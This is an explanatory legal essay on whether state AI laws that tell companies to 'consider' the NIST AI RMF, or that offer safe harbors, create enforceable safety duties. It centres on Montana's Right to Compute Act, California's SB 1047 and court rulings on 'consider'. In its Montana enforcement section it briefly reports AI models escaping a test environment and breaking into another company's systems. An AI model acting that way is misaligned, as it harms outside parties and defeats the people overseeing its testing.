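# Do "consider the framework" clauses and safe harbors create real AI safety duties?

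## The kinds of clause, and what makes a legal duty real

Suppose a US state passes a law on artificial intelligence (AI) that contains no safety rules of its own. Instead, it refers to the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), voluntary guidance published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A recruiting firm that screens job applicants with AI software never reads the framework. The software later rejects several qualified people for bad reasons. Someone then has to work out what happens to the firm, perhaps an applicant's lawyer or the state's attorney general, and eventually perhaps a judge.

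Whether a clause creates a real duty depends mostly on the few words that connect the law to the framework. Depending on that wording, a firm that ignores the framework may owe a penalty, may only lose a possible defense in court, or may have done nothing that is easy to show was wrong. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the policy group Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), found that Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana each tied outside standards into their AI laws differently, so following the same framework gives a company different protection in different states.

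### Five kinds of clause

Real statutes are long and often combine several kinds of clause, so invented sentences show the differences better.

A consider clause tells someone to take a standard into account but not to follow it. An example would be, "A deployer shall consider the NIST AI RMF when it designs its risk management program." (A deployer is a business that puts an AI system to use; a developer builds one.) The recruiting firm has broken this clause because nobody there read the framework. But if one employee had spent an afternoon reading it and written a memo rejecting all of it, the firm could argue that it had complied. Montana has a clause of roughly this type for AI in critical infrastructure.

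Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a law by naming it instead of writing out its contents, as in "A deployer shall comply with the NIST AI RMF." Private associations wrote many fire and electrical codes, which became law when a state or city adopted them by name. Under such a clause, the recruiting firm is in breach even if it writes a memo explaining its disagreement.

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated condition, such as following a recognized framework: "A deployer that follows the NIST AI RMF has an affirmative defense to any action under this Act." The defendant must raise and prove an affirmative defense, which defeats or limits a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true. A company that ignores the framework does not break the law by doing so. It is worse off only if someone sues it over something else and it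 cannot use this defense. The incentive to follow the framework therefore depends on the liability the company would otherwise face, and is weak if nobody would have sued anyway.

A deemed-compliance clause treats compliance with another law or standard as compliance with the law that contains it: "A bank that complies with its federal regulator's guidance on models complies with this Act." Unlike a safe harbor, which gives the bank an excuse, this clause means the bank has legally done what the Act requires. How much the clause improves safety depends on how demanding the federal guidance is and whether anyone checks that the bank follows it.

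The remaining kind of clause requires a company to publish a framework and follow it: "A large developer shall publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and shall comply with it." California, New York and Illinois require such a document, called a frontier AI framework, in similar forms. Because the company writes the rules, skipping a certain kind of test breaks the law only if the company's framework promised to test every model that way.

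Colorado's original AI Act combined different kinds of clause. According to Fryc, it required deployers to run a risk management program aligned with NIST's framework or a comparable one, and it offered an affirmative defense to companies that complied with such a framework.

### What the laws point to

Fryc says legislatures point to outside documents because AI changes faster than legislation can. A standards body can also call on technical staff that most state legislatures lack. A less flattering explanation is that naming a voluntary framework lets a legislature act on safety without demanding much of companies. FPF's *The State of State AI*, a review of 2025 legislation, found lawmakers moving away from mandates such as impact assessments and toward disclosure. The few governance duties that survived were generally "softer", and Utah, for instance, tied its own to an affirmative defense.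 Both motives are probably at work, and the choice of clause hints at the balance between them, since a legislature that only wanted to keep up with the technology could incorporate the framework by reference and make it binding.

NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce, so it cannot make its AI risk management framework binding. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that NIST's frameworks carry no legal force of their own. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework, and NIST took public comments on two drafts and held three workshops before finishing it. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence long.

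Govern covers organization-wide matters such as who answers for AI risk, what training staff get and whether there is an inventory of the AI systems in use. Under Map, which covers context, the recruiting firm would write down what its screening software is for, whom it could hurt and how badly, and then make a first decision about whether to use it. Under Measure, the firm would test the software for bias and other problems before using it and regularly afterwards, and record the results. Under Manage, it would act on those findings by ranking the risks, planning responses to the serious ones and keeping a way to switch the system off. The possible responses include accepting the risk.

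The NIST framework imposes few conditions. Its actions "do not constitute a checklist," and users may choose among the subcategories according to their resources. Each organization also sets its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. This flexibility suits a voluntary guide for organizations of every size, but it leaves some doubt about whether a company could violate the framework even if a law made it binding.

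The document is also changing. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carries a notice that version 1.0 is under revision. A similar notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* adds, as background, that in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On September 29, 2026, President Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes. By the next day, NIST's topic page on AI, online since 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*, although it still listed the framework under its old name. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that the order does not change existing state laws. A state law may therefore end up citing a framework by a title that its publisher no longer uses.

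A court could easily disregard a change in a framework's title, but a change in its content is more serious because someone has to decide which version a company must consider or follow.

ISO/IEC 42001, the other document that AI laws often name, relies on a separate vocabulary standard for its terms and includes a rule for which edition of a cited document applies. If a reference gives a date, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition applies. A legislature can adopt the same rule in a sentence, but if it chooses the latest edition, it lets an outside body rewrite part of its law.

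Two international standards organizations, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organization runs some part of its business. The standard requires one for AI, with a risk assessment, an assessment of the system's impact on people, internal audits and regular review by management. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls in its main annex, under nine objectives. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard offers certification. Accredited bodies examine the organization and issue a certificate that typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

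A certificate gives a court or regulator something definite to examine, which is an advantage over NIST's framework. But it certifies the organization. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs how a company runs its AI work and leaves others to define what level of risk is unacceptable. According to its introduction, the standard also "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so two certified companies may manage risk differently. The text is copyrighted and only a preview is free, so a law that incorporated it would be partly behind a paywall.

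If made law, most of what both documents recommend would create process duties, which require a firm to take certain steps but not to reach a certain level of safety. The recruiting firm could take every step and still end up with software that rejects the wrong people. Process duties can still be worth having, since a firm that tests for bias is more likely to find it.

### Who can sue, and who has to prove what

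Even where no AI statute exists, a person harmed by a company that ignores the framework can sue it for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken and causing harm as a result. The plaintiff (the person suing) has the burden of proof, which in an ordinary civil case means showing that the claim is more likely true than not.

Courts often look to industry standards to decide what reasonable care was. Fryc cites a South Carolina decision from 2000 that called such evidence "often highly probative" in a suit against a school district, and a federal decision from Florida in 2012 that accepted advisory guidelines as relevant but not conclusive in a suit against a cruise line. Fryc also writes that courts are already using frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. But the decisions cited for the use of industry standards all predate the release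 of NIST's framework in January 2023, so this claim is better read as a plausible forecast. Meeting a standard also does not always protect a company. In one of Fryc's examples, a company met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn about it, so it could not count on its compliance to show good faith.

If a jury could already hear that the recruiting firm ignored NIST's advice, a statute that names the framework adds something only where it changes who can sue, what they must prove or what they can win.

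Much of that change comes through the burden of proof, which an affirmative defense places on the company. FindLaw, a legal reference site, defines an affirmative defense as one that gives some other reason why the defendant is not liable, without denying the plaintiff's allegations, and notes that the defendant has to prove it. The company must also raise the defense in its first formal answer to the suit or risk losing the right to use it, according to USLegal's entry on affirmative defenses. So a firm that followed the framework faithfully but kept no records might well fail to prove its defense.

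Other laws use a rebuttable presumption, which a court takes as true until the other side produces enough evidence against it. If the firm proved that it followed the framework, the court would infer that it took reasonable care. The rejected applicant would then have to produce evidence to overcome that inference, perhaps from company files the applicant has never seen. This is much harder under some presumptions than others. Lieu (2024) argues in *Effectively Irrebuttable Presumptions* that some presumptions in US immigration proceedings can be rebutted only in name. Depending on what evidence a court accepts as enough, a safe harbor in this form could be close to immunity in practice, or could give the firm very little protection.

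None of this applies unless somebody is entitled to bring a case. A private right of action lets individuals, not only the government, sue over a breach of a statute. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) reports that some states included one in AI laws they passed in 2025. Other laws leave enforcement to the attorney general, who can investigate a company and ask a court for penalties or an order to stop. An attorney general can see patterns that a single applicant cannot, but the office has a limited staff and many other laws to enforce. A duty that only the attorney general can enforce may go years without a case, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether companies obeyed it or nobody checked.

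### Four questions to ask of any duty

Whether a legal duty is real, in the sense that matters for safety, depends on four questions. Can any conduct break it? Can someone enforce it? Does breaking it lead to a sanction such as a fine, damages or a court order? Does the duty change what companies do?

An ordinary speed limit shows how they work. If the sign reads 65 miles per hour and a driver does 80, the driver has plainly broken the rule, and nobody has to decide what counts as good driving to see that. A police officer with a radar gun can enforce the limit, and the driver gets a fine and points on their license. The limit mostly changes how people drive, but so does their guess about enforcement. On many highways, traffic settles a little above the limit, around the speed that drivers believe the police will tolerate.

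By contrast, a yellow sign before a sharp curve only advises a speed, such as 45 mph. In most US states, a driver who takes the curve at 50 has not broken the law just by exceeding the advised speed. But if the driver crashes, the sign is good evidence of carelessness. A voluntary framework with no statute behind it has much the same legal effect.

The fourth question needs its own evidence because the answer doesn't follow from the other three. One company may pay a small fine every year and change nothing, while another may adopt a framework that no law requires because its customers or insurers insist on it. The fourth question matters especially for safe harbors. A company cannot break an offer of protection, so the answer to the first question is no, and the case for calling a safe harbor a safety measure depends almost entirely on whether companies change their practices to qualify.

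## Laws that tell a company to consider a framework

In April 2025 Montana enacted a "consider" clause as part of the Right to Compute Act (SB 212), which mostly restrains government. Under the act, a state or local rule that restricts the lawful private use of computers, including for AI, must be "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." The legislative tracking firm MultiState notes in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) that governments find this test, known as strict scrutiny, very hard to meet.

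The Act imposes only one duty on private companies, in the two sentences of section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). When a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must develop a risk management policy "after deploying the system." The policy must be "reasonable" and must consider "guidance and standards in" the latest NIST AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognized framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements can take the policy's place.

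### Montana's wording, phrase by phrase

The Act takes its list of critical infrastructure from a trespass law. That law's *Definitions* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) cover 22 kinds of facility, including refineries, power lines, dams, water treatment plants, rail yards and prisons. The list omits hospitals and banks, perhaps because the law was written to keep intruders out of industrial sites.

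Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) for the Act, a deployer is any individual, company or other organization that "utilizes" an AI system. There is no minimum size, so a small town's water department probably counts. The company that built the system has no duties under this section unless it also uses the system.

The word "critical" narrows the duty considerably. An AI system is critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision," which the legislature did not define. Colorado's 2024 AI Act used the same phrase for decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, software that sets the chlorine level in a town's water might not be critical, because it makes no decisions about individuals. A court would more likely include decisions with serious physical effects, because the section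 concerns places like dams and refineries, but a deployer could still argue for the narrower meaning.

The section also exempts software meant to detect a pattern in how decisions are made, or a departure from that pattern, which might include a tool that flags when an operator's choices differ from past practice. It exempts chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations too, as long as an acceptable use policy forbids them to generate unlawful content. A dam operator who opens a gate because a chatbot recommended it may therefore be outside the section.

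The phrase "after deploying the system" sets no deadline. A utility could run its plant on AI for a year without a policy and argue that it still meant to write one. A court might well imply a reasonable time limit, but deployers can't tell from the text when that limit would expire. The order is also odd for safety, because NIST's framework recommends testing a system before using it, and a company that first reads the framework after deployment is too late to follow that advice.

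The deployer must "develop" a policy. The section has no requirement to follow it, review it, publish it or send it to anyone.

As the clause is worded, the policy must consider the framework, so a lawyer could argue that the document itself has to show the consideration. That makes the clause slightly stricter than one that tells a company to consider a framework, which a manager could satisfy by reading it and leaving no trace of it in the policy. But one framework is enough, because the legislature joined the options with "or", and the last option is any "nationally or internationally recognized" framework. No agency keeps a list of which ones qualify.

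The section specifies the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so a deployer that relies on that framework and writes its policy after the next revision must consider the new text. A deployer that already has a policy by then apparently does not have to change it.

The section cites a standard from the International Organization for Standardization as "ISO/IEC 4200", almost certainly a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. The misprint has little legal effect. Courts generally correct a clerical error when the intended meaning is obvious, and here the text describes the document as an AI standard. Even if a court refused, a company that used ISO/IEC 42001 could rely on the option for other recognized frameworks. Ohio legislators copied the error into their own bill. The official summary of that bill, *H.B. 392 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson, 2025), repeats it, as does the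 law firm Orrick's *Montana* page, part of a tracker for companies that need to know which AI laws apply to them. Anyone who had tried to obtain the standard would have noticed the error, so its repetition suggests that people have not read the clause closely.

The sentence about federal plans may leave the biggest gap. It covers "a plan prepared under federal requirements" but doesn't require the plan to be about AI. Many water utilities already write emergency response plans under federal law. Read literally, the sentence would let such a plan satisfy the whole section even if the plan never mentioned AI. Even though the section doesn't include such a limit, a court would probably infer that the plan must deal with roughly the same risks, because the sentence comes straight after one about AI policies.

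### The shutdown requirement that Montana dropped

Zolnikov's original bill, which entered the legislature on January 24, 2025 (LegiPlex, *Montana Senate Bill SB212*), was much tougher. The first version of the *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025) required a deployer to be able to disable the AI system's control of the facility and return it to human control "within a reasonable amount of time." The deployer also had to implement a risk management policy, review it every year and test it. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without AI. These duties applied to any AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, with no exclusions.

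A company could clearly have violated that version. An inspector could have asked a utility to switch off the AI and checked whether the staff could run the plant without it.

In the Senate's energy and technology committee, Zolnikov asked for an amendment to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) that deleted the requirements for a shutdown capability, a fallback mechanism, an annual review and testing. The amendment replaced them with the consider clause, including its misprint, and the sentence on federal plans. It also limited the duty to critical AI and added the exclusions. The Senate then passed the bill 50–0 on March 1 and the House agreed 61–38 on March 28, according to the roll calls in PolicyRisk's *Montana SB 212*. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, and it took effect immediately.

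The old requirement still appears on LegiPlex, where a caption describes a bill "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure." Someone who looks up the Act there could easily think that Montana has an off-switch law.

The amendment also changed the bill's examples of compelling government interests, meaning purposes important enough to justify restricting the use of computers. The original examples included making sure that people could shut down an AI system in charge of critical infrastructure and take back control. The amendment replaced that example with making sure that the facility "develops a risk management policy." The list is open-ended, so a Montana county or state agency could still argue that an off switch serves a compelling interest. But it would have to win that argument under strict scrutiny, without the example that would have settled it. The legislature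 could still pass a stricter statute.

### A water utility that rejects everything

Suppose a town's water utility lets an AI system set the chlorine dose and run the pumps, and the system counts as critical. After switching it on, a manager reads NIST's framework, writes "rejected" beside each of the 72 subcategories, and files a one-page policy that mentions this review.

The utility has a good case that its policy considers the framework. "Consider" doesn't mean "agree with", and the manager has better proof of having read the framework than most companies will have. A court could find a breach on this point only if it expected the utility to give reasons as well as keep a record.

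Whether the utility has complied then depends on whether the page's contents are "reasonable." If the page only promises that the operations manager will watch the system and deal with problems as they come up, a court could easily find that unreasonable for equipment that could poison a town. But a court could accept a page that bars the AI from setting the dose outside a fixed range, has an operator test the water by hand every four hours, and lets any operator switch to manual control. That policy would protect people fairly well, even though it is just as short and comes from a manager who rejected every one of NIST's suggestions.

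So "reasonable" adds a minimum of substance that "considers" lacks. Considering the framework can also produce evidence about whether a company acted reasonably. NIST's framework recommends keeping a way to switch a system off. If the manager wrote "rejected" beside that item without a reason, and the system later overdosed the water, the sheet would be damaging evidence that the utility knew of a sensible precaution and declined it. A careful company would therefore want a reason for each rejection, and finding one might change some decisions, though a cynical company would write less down.

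One limit of the word "reasonable" is that it describes the policy, not the utility's conduct. If the operators never do the four-hourly tests, the utility has still developed a reasonable policy. The committee struck out "implement" and "test" during drafting, which is evidence against requiring the utility to follow its policy, though a court might still hold that a policy nobody follows doesn't count.

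The Act's effect is also limited because negligence law already requires the utility to take reasonable care. Section 2-10-205 mainly adds a duty to have a written policy that engages with a framework. The clearest violation would be having no policy at all, which at least would be easy to prove.

### Nobody in particular enforces it

Even that breach has no stated consequence. The *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as the Montana Legislature passed it, has no penalty, no private right of action, and no agency or official in charge of enforcing it. The Montana Code Annotated's contents list shows seven sections for the act, none of them on enforcement. Orrick's tracker lists "N/A" under enforcement and penalties.

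The legislature directed that the other provisions in the same chapter of the code also apply to the Act, and one of them creates a right to sue. That provision, the Montana Code Annotated's *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025), lets property owners challenge state agencies that skipped a required step before acting. It can't be used against a company.

That leaves ordinary lawsuits. A resident who fell ill from overdosed water could sue the utility for negligence and offer the missing policy as evidence of carelessness. Courts often give weight to a breach of a safety statute, but it is uncertain how a Montana court would treat this one. The resident would also have to show that the breach caused the illness, which is difficult because the utility could have satisfied the law with a document that nobody had to follow.

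Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has confronted AI companies, but on other grounds. In May 2026, he and nine other Republican attorneys general asked federal regulators to look closely at OpenAI before it went public, according to Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026). In August, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, Knudsen and 14 other attorneys general wrote to the company. In the letter, issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop that kind of testing until it could show the tests were under control. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes," but did not cite the Right to Compute Act.

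They had no reason to cite section 2-10-205, since it covers AI that controls critical infrastructure and the models were taking a cybersecurity test. Their choice of statutes is still informative, because when these officials wanted leverage over an AI company, they turned to broad older laws that they already had the power to enforce. Alabama, which also signed the letter, later issued a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, names the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as a law OpenAI may have violated. No public action by Knudsen's office appears to rest on section 2-10-205, though a private lawsuit that mentioned it in passing would be harder to spot.

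### California's version had an enforcer

A law can tell a company to "consider" guidance and still be enforceable. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which applied to developers of AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill required that a developer, in meeting its obligations, "shall consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, a state agency and other reputable standards bodies. A matching clause covered companies that operate large computing clusters.

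Considering a framework is a large part of the duty in Montana's law. SB 1047 would have added it to duties that were already demanding. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, write and follow a safety protocol, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the section that contained the consider clause. The auditor would therefore have had to assess whether the developer had considered NIST's guidance, and include the answer in a report that the attorney general could read.

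The attorney general could also have sued. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a first penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. A developer that failed to consider the guidance, but caused no harm or threat, would have faced a court order and perhaps legal costs, but not that penalty. Cluster operators could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation of their section even if no one was hurt. Their consider clause was in that section, so on paper an operator could have been fined just for failing to consider NIST's guidance.

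Still, the guidance had a modest role even here. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. These included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, but not whether it took outside guidance seriously.

An earlier version of the bill, analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers that could not rule out dangerous capabilities in a model to "implement all covered guidance." This included NIST's guidance, standards from other bodies, and practices that experts in academia or nonprofits generally recognized. That duty was far stronger than a duty to "consider" guidance, but also strange, because a developer can't implement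 all of the advice if two experts disagree. The change to "consider" weakened the bill and probably also made it workable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so no court ever interpreted the clause. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that he objected to the bill singling out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, a criticism that has little bearing on the clause.

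Montana's drafters seem to have worked from California's SB 1047. Both that bill and Zolnikov's original contain a sentence that begins "When enacting a full shutdown" and calls for the company to consider disruption to critical infrastructure "as appropriate." SB 1047 defined "full shutdown," but Montana's bill used the term without a definition, perhaps because someone copied it from elsewhere.

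### Right-to-compute bills in other states

Other states have taken up Montana's right to compute more readily than its consider clause, which only Montana appears to have enacted. Arizona's HB 2342, a law passed in the same month, only stops local governments from restricting computing in people's homes, according to MultiState.

New Hampshire's HB 1124 left the clause out, so the New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) would not have required any company to write a policy or look at a framework. The bill builds on a model Right to Compute Act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. It did keep Montana's example of a compelling interest, ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure "develops a risk management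 policy," so the state could have required such a policy later. The House passed the bill in March 2026. The docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it to interim study in May, which shelved it for the session. A 2025 proposal to put a right to compute in the state constitution had also made little progress.

Ohio's HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, uses a stronger verb than "consider". As two state representatives introduced it in July 2025, the bill would have required anyone running AI in critical infrastructure to implement a policy that "conforms to" NIST's framework, a second recognized framework and all applicable federal regulations. The policy was due before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, which fixes the gap in Montana's timing. A House committee then softened the bill by letting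 the operator choose between NIST's framework and another recognized one, though the policy must still conform to federal regulations.

Supporters have described the bill as stricter than it is. The Buckeye Institute's *A Smart AI Rule to Run in the AI Race*, an opinion piece from an Ohio think tank, says it requires AI developers to adhere to NIST's safety standards. The duty falls on whoever implements or operates the system, who may not have developed it. Under the committee's text, that operator could skip NIST's framework altogether. Neither version contains a penalty or names anyone to enforce the duty.

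## How courts read "consider"

Montana's clause seems never to have reached a court, but legislatures have required people to "consider" things for decades. Environmental regulators must consider costs, judges must consider sentencing guidelines, and pension trustees must give "appropriate consideration" to the facts before they invest. The rulings on these duties are the best available guide to how a court would treat a company that ignored an AI framework it had to consider.

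The argument that such a company has broken a real duty needs four premises:

1. Considering something means actually thinking about it, so a mention of it is not enough.
2. A court can find out whether the thinking happened.
3. Someone has the right to bring the case.
4. If the thinking did not happen, the court can order something that matters.

Courts have broadly accepted all four for government agencies, though the Supreme Court has recently made challenges harder to win. Much less of the argument holds for private companies.

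### How much thought the word requires

One of the clearest examples of how courts read "consider" comes from a dispute about paper mills. Under the federal water pollution law of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the waste that mills could discharge. Congress told EPA to consider the total cost of the controls "in relation to" the benefits of cleaner water. It also told EPA to "take into account" a longer list of factors, including the age of the equipment, engineering questions, energy use and side effects such as sludge and air pollution. The mills argued that EPA should have weighed the side effects against the cleaner water and worked out a net benefit.

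In *Weyerhaeuser v. Costle* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, rejected that argument. EPA did have to balance cost against benefit, at least roughly, because Congress had told it to relate the two. But it could decide how to think about the items on the longer list and how much weight to give each. It only had to inform itself about the size of each effect and reach its "own express and considered conclusion" about what followed. EPA had done enough by estimating the extra energy the mills would need, about 2.4 percent of the industry's total use, and the extra sludge they would have to dispose of.

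NIST's framework resembles the longer list, and a law that says only "consider" gives a court no way to rank the framework's many subcategories. Even so, the water utility manager who wrote "rejected" beside every subcategory might fail this fairly relaxed test. The sheet records an express conclusion, but nothing on it suggests that the manager found out how serious any of the risks was.

British law uses a stronger phrase. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, among other aims. In 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of software that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, who said the cameras had captured his face twice, sued. He complained, among other things, that the force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities.

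The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) sets out what due regard involves, drawing on earlier cases. An authority must have due regard before and while it forms a policy, "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind." It cannot delegate the duty, and it must obtain any relevant information it lacks.

The force argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and that the force could not learn from this check whether its software was biased. A constable had reviewed 290 alerts and reported no sign of bias. But the system deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert, so he did not know who had walked past the cameras and could not work out an error rate for each group. In his figures, 82 percent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 percent for men,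 although some of the false alerts for women involved two people with unusually generic features.

The force was left with assurances from the manufacturer. One of its executives said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal thought the secrecy might be understandable but held that the force had failed in its duty, because it had never checked for bias itself or had anyone independent do so.

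Many companies that deploy AI buy it from someone else and know as little about its training data as the police did. If a court read an AI law the way the judges read the Equality Act, those companies would have to test the AI or pay someone else to. A plain "consider" probably requires less, because the word "due" in the Equality Act lets a judge ask how much attention the risk deserved.

The ruling also had limits. The court did not find that the software was biased. It called the duty one "of process and not outcome," asked only for reasonable steps, and left the police to decide how much weight to give what they learned. South Wales Police said the judgment pointed to a limited number of policy areas that needed attention, the Law Gazette reported. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software for the force and London's Metropolitan Police, and published its results in 2023.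 The tests gave the force the kind of evidence that the court had found missing, and it went on using facial recognition.

### Can a court tell whether it happened?

An official can always claim to have considered something, and the D.C. Circuit dealt with such a claim in *Gordon P. Getty v. Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation* (Silberman, 1986). The corporation, a federal agency that insured deposits at savings banks, was selling a failing bank in Washington. Congress had told it to consider a list of priorities among buyers, which ranked institutions of the same type from the same state first and those of a different type from another state last. Gordon Getty, an individual investor whom the agency's own practice put in the top category, made an offer that would have cost the agency $59 million in assistance. The agency chose Citicorp, a large New York banking company, whose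 offer would have cost it $52 million.

The agency said in its order that it had given "full and due consideration" to the priorities, but Judge Silberman wrote that saying a factor was considered "is not a substitute for considering it." The judges checked the record and found that, at the meeting that approved the sale, the officials had discussed the price, Citicorp's integrity and how well it had run other savings banks, but nobody had mentioned the priorities. The three memos that the order relied on contained no analysis of them either.

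The agency lost because its extensive record had a conspicuous gap and it had to give that record to the court. It might still have lost with a thinner record, because an agency has to explain its decision well enough for a court to review it, even when no law requires formal findings. The agency's lawyers also argued that Getty was not really the kind of buyer Congress meant to favor. The court rejected this reasoning because the agency had not used it when it made the decision.

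British courts give similar weight to records made at the time. Garden Court Chambers' *The Public Sector Equality Duty* (2021), a set of training slides for lawyers, summarizes a leading 2013 case under which an authority need not mention the duty expressly, though doing so "reduces the scope for argument."

A court can more easily tell whether an agency considered something than whether it considered it enough. On the second question, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A transportation board had written a report of more than 3,600 pages on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The board noted that the line could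 lead to more drilling at one end and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyze either. The D.C. Circuit threw out the board's approval partly for that reason.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Five held that an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of a study deserve "substantial deference" as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness." The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the other three relied on a narrower ground: the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry, so it did not need to study the effects of that oil. A company could rarely use that argument to justify ignoring an AI framework, since it is usually free to act on whatever it learns.

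*National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticizes the majority's approach. It points out that in 2024 the Court had told judges to decide the meaning of statutes for themselves. In *Seven County* the Court agreed that the meaning of "detailed," NEPA's word for the report, was a legal question. But it then left the amount of detail in this report to the agency and spent only a few sentences on the difference. The comment calls the Court's approach "unmoored from any guiding principles." Courts could easily treat "consider" the same way, with judges defining the word and the agency mostly deciding how much consideration was enough.

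*Seven County* also departs less from precedent than it may seem. Glicksman's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* criticizes the ruling, and the Cato Institute's piece of the same title welcomes it, but both say the Supreme Court has always read NEPA's demands narrowly. According to the Cato Institute, no NEPA challenger has ever won there. The lower courts gave the statute most of its force.

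### Guidelines that judges may reject

Federal sentencing provides far more data than any of these disputes, because judges must consider the same guidance tens of thousands of times a year. The US Sentencing Commission writes guidelines that turn the facts of a crime and the offender's record into a range of months in prison. Judges generally had to stay within that range until 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. It held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory, but a judge still "shall consider" the range, along with other factors such as the nature of the crime and the need to protect the public.

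Two decisions from 2007 explain what that involves. As a student, Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy, but he quit and built a lawful career before prosecutors charged him. The guidelines range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *Gall v. United States*. Under that decision, a judge must calculate the range correctly and treat it as "the starting point and the initial benchmark," a phrase that The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* quotes as the rule courts have followed since. The judge may not presume that the range is reasonable and must explain the sentence, giving stronger reasons for a larger departure. A judge who skips one of these steps commits a procedural error, and an appeals court can send the case back.

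*Rita v. United States* shows that a judge who follows the guidance may need to explain very little. Victor Rita asked for a sentence below the recommended range because of his poor health, his military service and the danger he might face in prison. The judge listened, said only that the range was not inappropriate, and sentenced him to 33 months, the bottom of the range. The Supreme Court accepted this because the record showed that the judge had heard and understood the arguments. The Court also allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable.

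Together, the two rulings give judges a mild incentive to follow the guidelines. A judge who follows them can explain the decision briefly, while one who rejects them has to give reasons that another court may read. Montana's clause creates no such incentive, because a company doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone, whichever way it decides.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* reports that judges stayed within the range in 51.5 percent of 66,036 cases in fiscal year 2025. In about 17 percent, they used exceptions provided by the guidelines, mostly for defendants who had helped prosecutors or gone through a fast-track program. In the remaining 31.2 percent, they went outside the range based on the statute's other factors, which lawyers call a variance. Prosecutors had proposed or agreed to nearly a third of those variances. Judges varied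 below the range without such support in 17.2 percent of all cases and varied above it in 4.4 percent.

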